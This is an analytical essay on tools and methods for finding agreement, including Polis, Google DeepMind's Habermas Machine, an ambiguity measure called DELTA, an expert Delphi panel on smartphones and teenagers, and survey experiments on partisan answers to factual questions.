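In 2025 Bowling Green, the Kentucky city that had used Polis in 2018, held a much larger consultation on the future of the city and the surrounding county. Residents wrote short statements and voted on them in Polis. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the statements into topics and summarised the results. Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025) reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days, an average of about 131 each. They contributed 3,940 ideas, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

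Here the organisers used the model after the vote, so an error in its summary could mislead readers but could not change what people had voted on. The results also separate the size of a topic from support for an idea. The largest subtopic, entertainment venues and activities, contained 330 ideas, which shows only that people wrote a lot about it. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, the county's chief executive said that reusing the riverfront had more than 80% positive feedback. That figure measures overall approval, so it doesn't show whether the opinion groups agreed. The organisers stored no demographic data, so they could look for agreement between the opinion groups in the votes but not between, say, age groups or neighbourhoods.

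*Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes another Jigsaw project, We the People, in which over 2,500 Americans express their views in their own words, a model drafts propositions from what they say, and the participants vote on those propositions. Talk to the City lacks this voting step. The model's wording matters more than in Bowling Green, because people vote on the model's sentences. If the model shortened "keep it until they build more" to "keep it", the vote would measure support for the shorter version, and the resident who had set the condition might well vote against it.

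## The Habermas Machine: agreement on a whole written position

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, also writes text for people to vote on, but they vote on a whole paragraph, called a joint statement, instead of on separate propositions. Someone who accepts four sentences and rejects a fifth still has to give the paragraph a single rating. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

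### How the machine drafts a paragraph

A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. They answer a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" in about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 paragraphs from the opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software picks the winner of this simulated election. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
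3. The members rate and rank these winners, and the software selects the group's favourite.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the favourite.
5. The machine drafts revised paragraphs in the same way, now using the critiques as well. The members rank these too, then choose between the best revised paragraph and the earlier favourite.

The drafting model learned from paragraphs that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and the predicting model learned from their rankings. Neither model checks facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can therefore lead to an ill-informed joint statement.

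Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the paragraphs in pairs. If a majority prefers one paragraph to each of the others, that paragraph wins, and near-identical paragraphs cannot split the vote. Every member's vote counts equally and the method does not sort members into opinion groups, so a paragraph can win without agreement across groups. If three of the five members prefer the same paragraph to every alternative, it wins however much the other two dislike it. Chooi and colleagues propose a rule under which a large enough minority could exclude that paragraph.

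An earlier version, which *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes, predicted how strongly each member would agree with a draft. It then combined the predicted scores *u* of the *n* members:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0, the formula gives the average score. As α approaches 1, it gives the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as α grows without limit, it gives the lowest score. The two ways of scoring agreement between groups, the product and the minimum, therefore belong to the same family as the average.

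If four members would give one draft scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another draft 5 each, the first draft has the higher average (5.5 to 5) but the lower geometric mean (4.3 to 5) and the lower minimum (1 to 5). In the 2022 experiments, however, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating.

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the newer system uses rankings because it is doubtful that strength of feeling can be compared between people. Participants could also exaggerate to gain influence over an average.

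### What endorsement means

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediators were not professionals. In each group the researchers chose one person at random to write the joint statement, and offered that person training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants saw only unrevised versions in this test, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer paragraphs (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

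In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised paragraph to the initial one 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions that used the critiques above new drafts that ignored them, so people were not simply favouring whatever they read last.

The result that looks most like consensus comes from participants' ratings of a one-sentence position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions, rather than from their ratings of the paragraphs. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, which suggests that the mediation changed some minds. But more than 60% of the groups in the first set remained divided or had a neutral member, even though endorsement of the paragraphs was generally high.

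In 30% of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they said it had not changed. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final joint statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Some may have found that it expressed their own view better. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that people may endorse a paragraph because it fairly reports the outcome of a discussion, including what remains in dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* similarly defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, though they may not believe it deeply. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a member believes any particular sentence.

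*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. On this view, a machine that searches for the text people are most likely to endorse may work against the free exchange of reasons that Habermas valued.

### What the paragraph leaves out

The 2022 paper includes a randomly chosen example in which three people discuss whether to lower speed limits. The first is fine with the higher limits but wants some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wants lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel, releases tyre particles into the air and kills people, while hardly shortening journeys. The third is mostly happy with the limits and likes the reduced ones near schools.

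The model wrote that speed limits "are currently appropriate" and that there should be stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel use and pollution. Two of the three people had asked for some limits to be lowered, but the paragraph leaves out both requests, along with the second person's claims about deaths and journey times. Nobody had mentioned education. The model turned the second person's factual claims about fuel and pollution into a proposal to educate drivers, which is easier to accept than a lower limit.

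Dong and colleagues reprint a more detailed joint statement from the newer system, on prisons. It supports community punishment and rehabilitation, and accepts that overcrowding may require new prisons as long as rehabilitation does not suffer. But it also asserts that much evidence suggests prison can harm prisoners "with no benefit to the wider community". Its last sentence reserves prison for people who are a danger to society, and imprisoning them presumably does benefit the wider community. A vote on the paragraph cannot show who accepted the claim about evidence, who overlooked it, and who tolerated it for the sake of the proposals.

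This statement came from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the organisers recruited to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not. After the discussions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the participants had become better informed.

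The papers also contain more systematic evidence about content than these single examples. Outside raters judged the Habermas Machine's paragraphs clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. This is reassuring, but it compares the summaries with each other, not with the opinions they summarise. The raters found no difference in how well the two kinds of paragraph included the minority view.

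The 2022 researchers sometimes secretly left one or two people's opinions out of the model's input. On a seven-point scale, those people rated their agreement with the resulting paragraph about half a point lower than the people whose opinions were included. The two groups rated its quality almost the same. If the model had been writing platitudes that suit everyone, leaving out people's opinions should not have affected how much they agreed. Half a point is a modest effect, though, and much of the text could still have been generic.

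About half of the rounds in the same experiments began with people on both sides of the question. In 41% of these, everybody agreed at least slightly with the same draft by the model. Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, doubt that the groups had notable conflicts to resolve, and note that the data were not public. They propose comparing people's positions aspect by aspect. For instance, two people who disagree about hunting for food may both oppose trophy hunting and want hunting to be sustainable. A language model predicts these positions from what people have written, so those people would still have to confirm them.

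### How the minority fared

Tessler and colleagues tested whether joint statements favoured the majority, using a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "No, I disagree" and those for "Yes, I agree", and found where each opinion and each joint statement fell along it. They calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need to explain the joint statement's position.

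The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial paragraphs and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have given the minority more than its proportional share.

But this measures only how far a paragraph leans towards one side. A paragraph can move towards the middle because the machine added a minority argument or because it deleted a majority one. In the speed limit example, counting the surviving requests would have revealed much more than a position on a line. The method also places opinions imperfectly, since the positions it assigned correlated at 0.64 with the ratings people gave themselves.

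Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it, whatever the paragraphs contained. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

### A measure of ambiguity

Google DeepMind released the data from the later experiments, unlike the 2022 data. Dong and colleagues used the released data, together with votes from Polis, to test whether vague texts get more agreement. They call their measure of ambiguity DELTA.

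In the Polis and Habermas tests, language models generated the cases, the raters and the ratings. To create concrete cases for the raters to judge, one model took two statements on the same subject and looked for proposals that fitted one but not the other. It also invented 30 raters, in pairs with opposing interests. A second model then answered, for each rater, whether the proposal was compatible with the statement and whether it contradicted the statement. The score was 1 if the answers were "compatible" and "does not contradict", 0 if they were "not compatible" and "contradicts", and ½ for any other combination.

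If x̄ is the raters' average on a case, their disagreement is 4x̄(1 − x̄). This is 0 when they all give the same clear answer and 1 when they split evenly. The ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all cases.

In this invented example, ten raters compare three statements about rent control with three measures the council might take. Each percentage is the share of raters who think the measure is compatible with the statement, with the disagreement in brackets.

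| Measure | "Rents should be fair" | "Rents should rise by at most 3% a year" | "Housing matters to the city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rises at 5% | 60% (0.96) | 10% (0.36) | 100% (0) |
| End rent control | 50% (1.00) | 0% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Cap rises at 3%, except in new buildings | 70% (0.84) | 70% (0.84) | 100% (0) |
| Ambiguity score | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0 |

"Rents should be fair" is highly ambiguous, because people who want opposite policies can each claim that it supports them. "Housing matters to the city" has no ambiguity, because everyone knows it implies nothing about any of the measures, but that also makes it the least informative of the three.

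### Vague statements in Polis

The Polis votes came from vTaiwan's consultation on Uber and three consultations for Austria's climate assembly in 2022. Dong and colleagues measured cross-group agreement as the lower of the two opinion groups' agreement rates.

| Consultation | Statements compared | Link between ambiguity and cross-group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 63 | none |
| Production and consumption | 126 | none |
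| Housing | 91 | no stable link |
| Energy | 133 | negative |

These are the statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded. The researchers repeated the analysis with many other cut-offs, and none of the consultations showed a stable positive link. In the energy consultation the rank correlation was negative at every cut-off, and between −0.14 and −0.30 for cut-offs from 10% to 40%. Dong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because it appeared in one of the four consultations.

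They left passes out of the agreement rates. Polis's own score would probably have rated vague statements lower, because someone who cannot tell what a statement means may well pass. Even without that penalty, vague statements did no better.

### Vague paragraphs in the Habermas Machine

For the joint statements, Dong and colleagues used eight of the citizens' assembly's nine questions. They dropped the one about whether the internet has been good for humanity because it is not about what anyone should do. They scored 612 winning paragraphs and then looked at the 203 rounds in which a group had started with members on both sides.

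In these rounds, vaguer paragraphs got fewer "strongly agree" answers but did not reduce disagreement much. Vagueness therefore seems mainly to have made people who would have agreed anyway less enthusiastic, rather than persuading opponents.

Dong and colleagues compared only the winning paragraphs, after the machine had discarded most of its drafts and participants had ranked the rest. Vagueness may have helped or harmed a draft at those earlier stages, but this comparison would not show it.

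### How far the test reaches

The measure's only check against human judgement used 20 invented university rules on free speech and 20 real campus controversies. Some rules were precise, such as a ban on inciting imminent lawless action, and others were vague, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Republicans, Democrats and independents judged what each rule permitted. The correlation between human and simulated raters was moderate, at 0.48. Nobody has made the same check for Polis statements or joint statements.

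The simulated raters could also be poorly matched to the people who had voted. One rater of the British statements about prisons was a simulated 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan who worried about property tax. For Polis, the raters read machine translations from Chinese and German. Random errors in the scores make real links harder to detect, so they could partly explain the lack of a positive link.

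The study is also observational, so ambiguous statements may differ from clear ones in length, tone or subject, and any of these differences could hide an effect of ambiguity. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read a vague or a precise version of the same proposal would test this more directly.

The study covers only proposals, which is its most important limit for agreement on facts. The researchers removed 27 statements from the Uber data by hand, including 22 that compared existing Uber and taxi services, such as the claim that UberX offered better quality on average. They explain that raters cannot apply a purely descriptive claim to a case. People with very different figures in mind can still agree on a vague factual statement such as "The number of flats fell." Dong and colleagues could have measured this by asking raters which figures would make the sentence true, but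 they did not.

### Clear statements with little content

Konya and colleagues think opposed groups typically agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on specific ones, and they warn that ranking statements by agreement alone may therefore favour the anodyne ones. This can be reconciled with the results on ambiguity, which three of the same researchers helped to produce, if the anodyne statements are clear. "Housing matters to the city" might win nearly every vote while scoring zero for ambiguity, and a list of such truisms would show no advantage for vague wording.

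The raters' answers could also provide a rough measure of how informative each statement is. In the rent example, at least nine of the ten raters think the 3% limit is incompatible with two of the three measures. The other two statements clearly rule out none. An organiser could count the measures each statement rules out and report that number next to the statement's level of agreement. Ravi and colleagues already use a language model to judge the quality of policy drafts, and it scores clarity and specificity separately.

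DELTA can score a truism as clear or ambiguous, depending on the question raters answer. Almost any proposal is compatible with a truism, so the wording used for Polis and the Habermas Machine makes a truism look clear. For the university rules, raters said whether a rule permitted an act and whether it prohibited the act. An empty rule might have no bearing on the act, and if all raters therefore answered no to both questions, the rule would get the maximum ambiguity score for that case.

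*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the text at every stage and see where a point had been dropped, but each stage could also drop points that only some tables had raised.

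### Voting on model-written statements one at a time

Konya and colleagues also used a language model to write the text, but their participants voted on each statement separately. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

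Participants wrote short answers to prompts and voted on some of each other's answers, and an algorithm predicted the missing votes. The organisers picked the answers that seemed acceptable to all three groups. A GPT-4 model extracted the separate ideas and reworded them, keeping the participants' phrases where it could. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the results. Finally, every participant voted on every statement, without any predicted votes, so a statement could lose support because of an error in the model's wording before anyone published it.

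| Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| *To residents of the region* | |
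| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% |
| A regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

The organisers did not publish separate figures for each side. The participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. Still, many people at the time doubted that even peacebuilders on the two sides could find meaningful common ground.

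The ten statements are all proposals, not facts that someone could look up, and some are more specific than others. An observer could tell whether a ceasefire had begun and whether the hostages were free. The proposal for a fund doesn't specify its size, donors or deadline, and the one for a right of self-determination leaves out borders. The call to end occupation and settlement expansion takes a definite side on a central dispute, and it got the lowest agreement. But the specific demand for a ceasefire got slightly more agreement than the much vaguer statement about trauma. Ten statements are too few to show whether specificity reduces agreement.

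The participants also ranked the statements. Konya and colleagues gave a demand one point each time a participant ranked it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, then averaged the points so that each side counted equally. The demand for a ceasefire scored 0.88 and the other four scored between 0.27 and 0.33, although all five had similar levels of agreement.

In their separate dialogue, the Israeli participants had said they would not accept the other side justifying the 7 October attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would rule out any talk of why the attack had happened. After discussion, the group agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was still acceptable. A vote could have passed the original wording without revealing that people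 read it differently.

The organisers later wrote a joint letter containing the five demands to world leaders. The lowest agreement rates imply that at least 62% of each side accepted all five. The letter also contains sentences that were not among the demands, including a causal claim that acknowledging both sides' trauma is essential for sustainable peace. Konya and colleagues report votes on the demands but none on the letter as a whole.

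## An expert panel that voted claim by claim on phones and teenagers

The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on proposals, which evidence alone cannot settle. In autumn 2024 four psychologists began a claim-by-claim vote among researchers on the disputed factual question of whether smartphones and social media harm teenagers' mental health. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they do, and that they helped cause a decline that began in the early 2010s. Critics replied that studies had found small, mixed or no effects.

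According to the National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a US committee decided that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Instead of seeking an overall verdict, a team led by Valerio Capraro with Laura Globig, Steve Rathje and Jay Van Bavel put 26 separate claims from Haidt's book to more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines for *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (2025). They invited people who had argued in journals that there was evidence of harm and people who had argued that there was not.

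The first survey also asked about the overall impact. Of 150 experts, 26% called it negative, 4% called it positive, and 67% said it depended on the context. This last answer is hard to dispute and, like "The effects were mixed" in the rent control example, it rules out very little.

### The Delphi method

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of surveys instead of meeting. They rate statements separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then rate revised statements. Anonymity should make it harder for senior or forceful members to sway the rest. *Take the Power Back* (2026) explains that organisers can also add items that participants suggest and remove those that miss a threshold set in advance.

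The threshold for consensus varies between studies. In *Expert consensus on barriers, facilitators and digital strategies to improve mental health*, which concerns young people with HIV in Zambia, ten experts rated 29 statements. The organisers required at least 70% agreement and ratings that lay close together, and 27 statements passed. Capraro and his colleagues aimed for 100% agreement within three rounds of rating.

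### One vote on the claims, three on the summaries

In the first of four surveys, the experts marked each claim as probably true or probably false, or said they had no idea. They also judged the evidence and suggested studies. Capraro then drafted several paragraphs on each claim, summarising the answers and the studies and ending with a conclusion. A review team checked the drafts.

In the other three surveys, the experts rated how accurately each text described the current state of knowledge. They could choose "inaccurate", "somewhat inaccurate", "I don't know", "somewhat accurate" or "accurate". After the second and third surveys, Capraro revised the texts in response to critical comments. Only the text on whether chronic sleep deprivation can damage mental health ended with all its ratings at "accurate" or "somewhat accurate".

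The experts therefore voted on the claims themselves only once. Someone who thinks a claim is false can still rate a text about it as accurate if the text describes the evidence as weak. Some experts seem to have missed this in the second survey and rated the claims instead of the texts, so the organisers explained the difference in the third survey.

| Kind of claim | Number | "Probably true" in the first survey | Text rated accurate or somewhat accurate in the last |
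|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in mental health and childhood | 7 | 41–91% | 95.0–99.2% |
| Causes of harm | 13 | 46–97% | 92.2–100% |
| Effects of three policies | 3 | 56–70% | 93.6–95.4% |
| Girls' use of social media, and the views of students and parents | 3 | 35–66% | 94.1–99.1% |

The answers in the first survey separated widely believed claims from doubtful ones. The organisers then rewrote the texts to meet objections, so by the last survey every text scored above 92%. Because the percentage is high whether a text reports strong evidence or hardly any, readers have to judge the strength of the evidence from the wording.

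Capraro and colleagues write that a majority of experts considered 23 of the 26 claims probably true. Their table shows a majority for only 21, although "probably true" was the most common answer for 23.

### Qualifications that added content, and others that removed it

These are some of the claims before and after the revisions, in shortened form:

| First wording | "Probably true" | Final conclusion | Text rated accurate or somewhat accurate |
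|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' mental health has declined in the US | 91% | There is evidence of a decline | 99.2% |
| Girls use visual social media more than boys | 66% | Girls use some platforms more, such as Instagram and TikTok, and boys use others more, such as YouTube | 99.1% |
| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | 82% | It can cause some sleep problems, but how far it causes sleep deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
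| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | 63% | The strength and even the direction of any effect probably depend on individual and social factors | 96.7% |
| Social media increases perfectionism among girls | 49% | It may be associated with perfectionism | 96.9% |
| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | 72% | There is some preliminary correlational evidence but almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |
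| A legal minimum age of 16 for social media accounts would benefit mental health | 56% | The evidence is insufficient to support or challenge this | 93.7% |

The revised claim about girls and visual platforms is more accurate and more informative because it names the platforms and corrects a generalisation that ignored YouTube. The claim about sleep also improved, because the new wording separates an effect with some support from a more serious one with less. It still omits the size of the sleep problems. One expert objected that the effects were too weak to support even this version, and according to a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2024), most reviews of media and sleep find the evidence insufficient for strong causal claims.

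The conclusion about perfectionism is much less informative than the original claim. "Increases" became "may be associated with", which is compatible with social media having no effect. Similarly, the claim that social media increases sexual predation and harassment of girls became a statement that it "may in some cases contribute", which a single case would be enough to make true.

Another conclusion is that girls' mental health declined more than boys' "for certain metrics". The short version doesn't name these metrics, but the full text names some, including depression and feelings of hopelessness. Keeping those details would have made the qualification informative.

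The revision about social deprivation is harder to judge. If the direction of the effect varies, then heavy use does isolate some people, which is all that the original "can cause" meant. The new wording adds that heavy use may help others, which corrects anyone who assumed that the harm was universal. But it doesn't identify any factor that a parent could use to work out which teenagers are at risk.

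The organisers turned the policy claims, which were originally predictions about teenagers, into conclusions about research. These conclusions described the research fairly. In the first survey, 71% of those who assessed the evidence on a minimum age said there were only opinions, theory or anecdotes. A legislator can learn from the conclusion that nobody has properly tested the policy, which is useful, but it gives no estimate of whether the policy would work. The panel also did not vote on whether governments should adopt the policy.

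Cautious wording can introduce errors. Two experts objected that the text on behavioural addiction wrongly said nobody had supplied experimental evidence. They cited a 2022 randomised experiment run by a group that included Matthew Gentzkow, a co-author of the panel's paper. The objection came in the last survey, after the organisers had stopped revising the texts, so they printed it beside the conclusion.

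### Why informed voters still produced hedged wording

The experts hedged even though they suggested 1,400 references and almost all the claims were factual, unlike most of the statements in Polis and vTaiwan. Non-experts, by contrast, may disagree about a fact because they have never seen the evidence.

The aim of unanimity probably explains much of it. Haidt and his chief researcher, Zach Rausch, who co-authored the study, write in After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones* that a few objectors were enough to force a more cautious revision. They say nearly everyone could accept the final wording on social deprivation because most interesting outcomes in the social sciences depend on individual and social factors. The panel was therefore close to the consensus bodies in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, where the least willing member determines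 what can pass. But Capraro did not have to satisfy every objector, since he could rebut a comment and the process ended after three rounds.

But some of the caution came from the evidence. In the first survey, 45% of experts said the evidence supported the claim about social deprivation, and 40% said it was mixed. Endorsing the claim without qualification would have misrepresented the panel's view of the research.

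Haidt and Rausch prefer the first survey as a guide for legislators, who they think should act on the balance of probabilities. They stress that more experts thought each claim true than false. Capraro and colleagues warn that some of these answers were opinions about questions with little evidence. A council or parliament would learn most from seeing both results together. 56% of the experts expected a minimum age to help, 18% did not, and 26% did not know, while nearly all accepted that the evidence was insufficient.

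Qualifications can also disappear after the vote. The newsletter After Babel reports a consensus that heavy use can cause sleep deprivation and that chronic sleep deprivation can damage mental health, which would complete a causal chain from phones to illness. But the panel's final text supports only "some sleep problems" and leaves the link to sleep deprivation unclear, so the two agreed conclusions do not establish that chain.

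### What counts as agreement

The headline percentages combine "accurate" and "somewhat accurate" ratings. If 120 experts all chose "somewhat accurate", the text would score 100%, the same as if they had all chosen "accurate". The average ratings suggest that this was not typical. In the last survey, the named experts who stayed with the project gave an average rating of 4.68 out of 5. Since "somewhat accurate" counts as 4, at least two thirds of their ratings must have been "accurate". Individual texts may have had weaker support, and the split for each one appears only in the paper's supplement.

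The organisers also excluded "I don't know" answers, so that only experts who felt able to judge a text affected its score. In Polis, by contrast, passes lower a statement's score. The text on when girls' mental health began to decline received 128 ratings, of which 117 were favourable, 4 were unfavourable and 7 were "I don't know". Its published score is 96.7%, but counting the "I don't know" answers would have lowered it to 91%.

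A high score also does not show that opposed groups agreed, because the organisers did not divide the experts into camps. At the start, only ten of the 150 experts described the overall impact as neutral or positive. A text could still have scored 92% in a final panel of 120 if all ten had rejected it. The organisers could have sorted the experts by their opening answers and reported the lowest level of agreement in any group.

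### Who took part

Several of the best-known sceptics, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, are missing from the author list. Capraro and colleagues say they personally invited all of them and that some may have answered anonymously. According to After Babel, Ferguson said he completed the first survey and later withdrew.

Ferguson writes in Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science* that he left because he felt the process was biased. The recruitment emails named Haidt and Jean Twenge, who also wrote a book on the dangers of phones, as part of the coordinating team. Some researchers told Ferguson they stayed away because they doubted the team's objectivity. The organisers reply that Haidt and Rausch helped formulate the claims but did not analyse the data or write the first draft of the paper. Capraro had never published on the subject or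 worked with either of them.

The experts who left after the second survey had rated the texts 3.55 on average, compared with 4.42 among those who stayed. Capraro and colleagues accept that critics may have been more likely to leave, but say that the later texts took account of the critics' comments. That may have improved the wording, but we don't know how the experts who left would have rated the result. Some people left for the opposite reason. After Babel mentions several well-known experts who found the statements too weak and too hedged.

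The co-authors whom Freethink quotes also disagree about the process. Mark Coulson found it inclusive and said the organisers had addressed all his comments. Ferguson says the earlier draft of the abstract that he saw contained far more qualifications. Pamela Rutledge blamed their removal on a journal's word limit and on pressure to present a firmer consensus, and said Haidt had urged a clearer statement of consensus than she felt the data warranted. The researchers have since retitled the paper *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*, dropping the word "consensus". According to the new abstract, "a large majority agree" on several points, and most of the other claims lacked sufficient evidence.

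The dispute has continued. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, June 2026) criticises Haidt's book in strong terms and presents the same four sceptics among six leading experts who challenge his claims.

### What nobody could vote on

The experts could not vote on whether social media also helps teenagers, because the claims came from one book about harm. Rachel Kowert, another co-author, told Freethink that she had repeatedly asked to include positive effects. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be important benefits but say they set out to examine harms. They also left out Haidt's claims about how video games and pornography affect boys, to keep the surveys from getting too long.

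The list also lacks the book's central claim, that phones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. It includes claims that the decline happened and about how phones might do harm, but none about how much of the decline is due to phones and social media. To judge the central claim, someone who accepts that mental health has worsened and that heavy phone use disturbs sleep would still need to know how many teenagers lose sleep this way, how much they lose, and how much worse they feel as a result.

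## Survey experiments on whether partisans accept the same facts

Voting on separate statements can help only if people who disagree about a verdict can agree on some of the facts behind it. Surveys of American voters give reason to doubt that they can. The US unemployment rate fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a national survey that year, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The statement "Unemployment has fallen since 1980" was true and easy to check, yet it would have failed the invented council's test of 70% support in each group.

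Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite these figures and ask whether the Democrats believed their own answers. People may answer a factual question in a way that shows support for their party, which political scientists call expressive responding. Their survey answers are then more partisan than their beliefs.

### Paying for correct answers

One way to test whether partisans accept the same facts is to pay them for correct answers, so that a wrong partisan answer costs them money. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some participants small sums in two experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. The payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In the second experiment, some people could also earn a smaller sum by admitting they did not know, and the gap shrank by about 80%.

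Offering a smaller payment for "don't know" helps separate knowledge from guessing. Suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 25 cents. Someone who wants the money should answer only if their best guess has more than a one in four chance of being right. If the gap between the parties narrows further when people can take the 25 cents, some of them must have been guessing in their party's favour. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but are often aware of this.

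Prior and colleagues asked national samples about economic conditions in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. The questions covered topics like unemployment, federal debt and health insurance, and a time limit made it hard to look up the answers. Some people received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 another group instead saw an on-screen message that it was "really important" to answer accurately.

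The researchers called an error congenial if it suited the person's party. Under Bush, a Republican who understated unemployment made a congenial error, and a Democrat who understated it made an uncongenial one. They measured bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones. In 2008 the results were:

| | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
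| Congenial errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Across the two surveys combined, money reduced the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The free appeal worked about as well as money in 2008, although both estimates are imprecise. But the appeal barely changed the share of correct answers. It mainly replaced errors that favored a person's party with errors that went against it, which moved the two parties' answers closer together.

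### Hidden knowledge or a different guess

Prior and colleagues believe that at least some partisans know an awkward fact and hide it. The incentives made no difference to people with little general knowledge of politics, who presumably had nothing to reveal. Better-informed people were more biased than the less informed, but only without the incentives.

Payment might also change how people guess. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. If money is at stake, the same person may think about friends who found work easily and give a lower number. Both answers are sincere guesses. Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, calls the first kind of reasoning congenial inference and distinguishes it from deliberate misreporting.

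The clearest evidence of misreporting is a study, described by Graham, in which Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. It is hard to see how anyone could give that answer as an honest guess.

Such clear cases are rare. Graham reanalysed 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents. On average, Democrats and Republicans differed by 19% of the answer scale, and treatments meant to reduce expressive responding narrowed this gap to 14%. Paying respondents for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, more than most treatments did. Both explanations predict that strong partisans and educated people will respond most to the treatments, but Graham found little sign of either pattern.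 Bullock and Lenz (2019) had also concluded in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that partisan answers often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that the cause is difficult to determine.

The early experiments therefore found effects in the right direction, but their largest effects are not typical. Two recent studies of forecasts show how much the results can vary. Participants in these studies could not cheat by looking up the answers, because the statistics they were forecasting did not exist yet.

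*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey in which Graham asked over 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict the next figures for growth, unemployment and inflation. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Offering $2 for a correct forecast reduced the gap only to 0.38, which was not a statistically significant change. People offered the reward spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look for information, but they mostly kept to their party's view of the economy.

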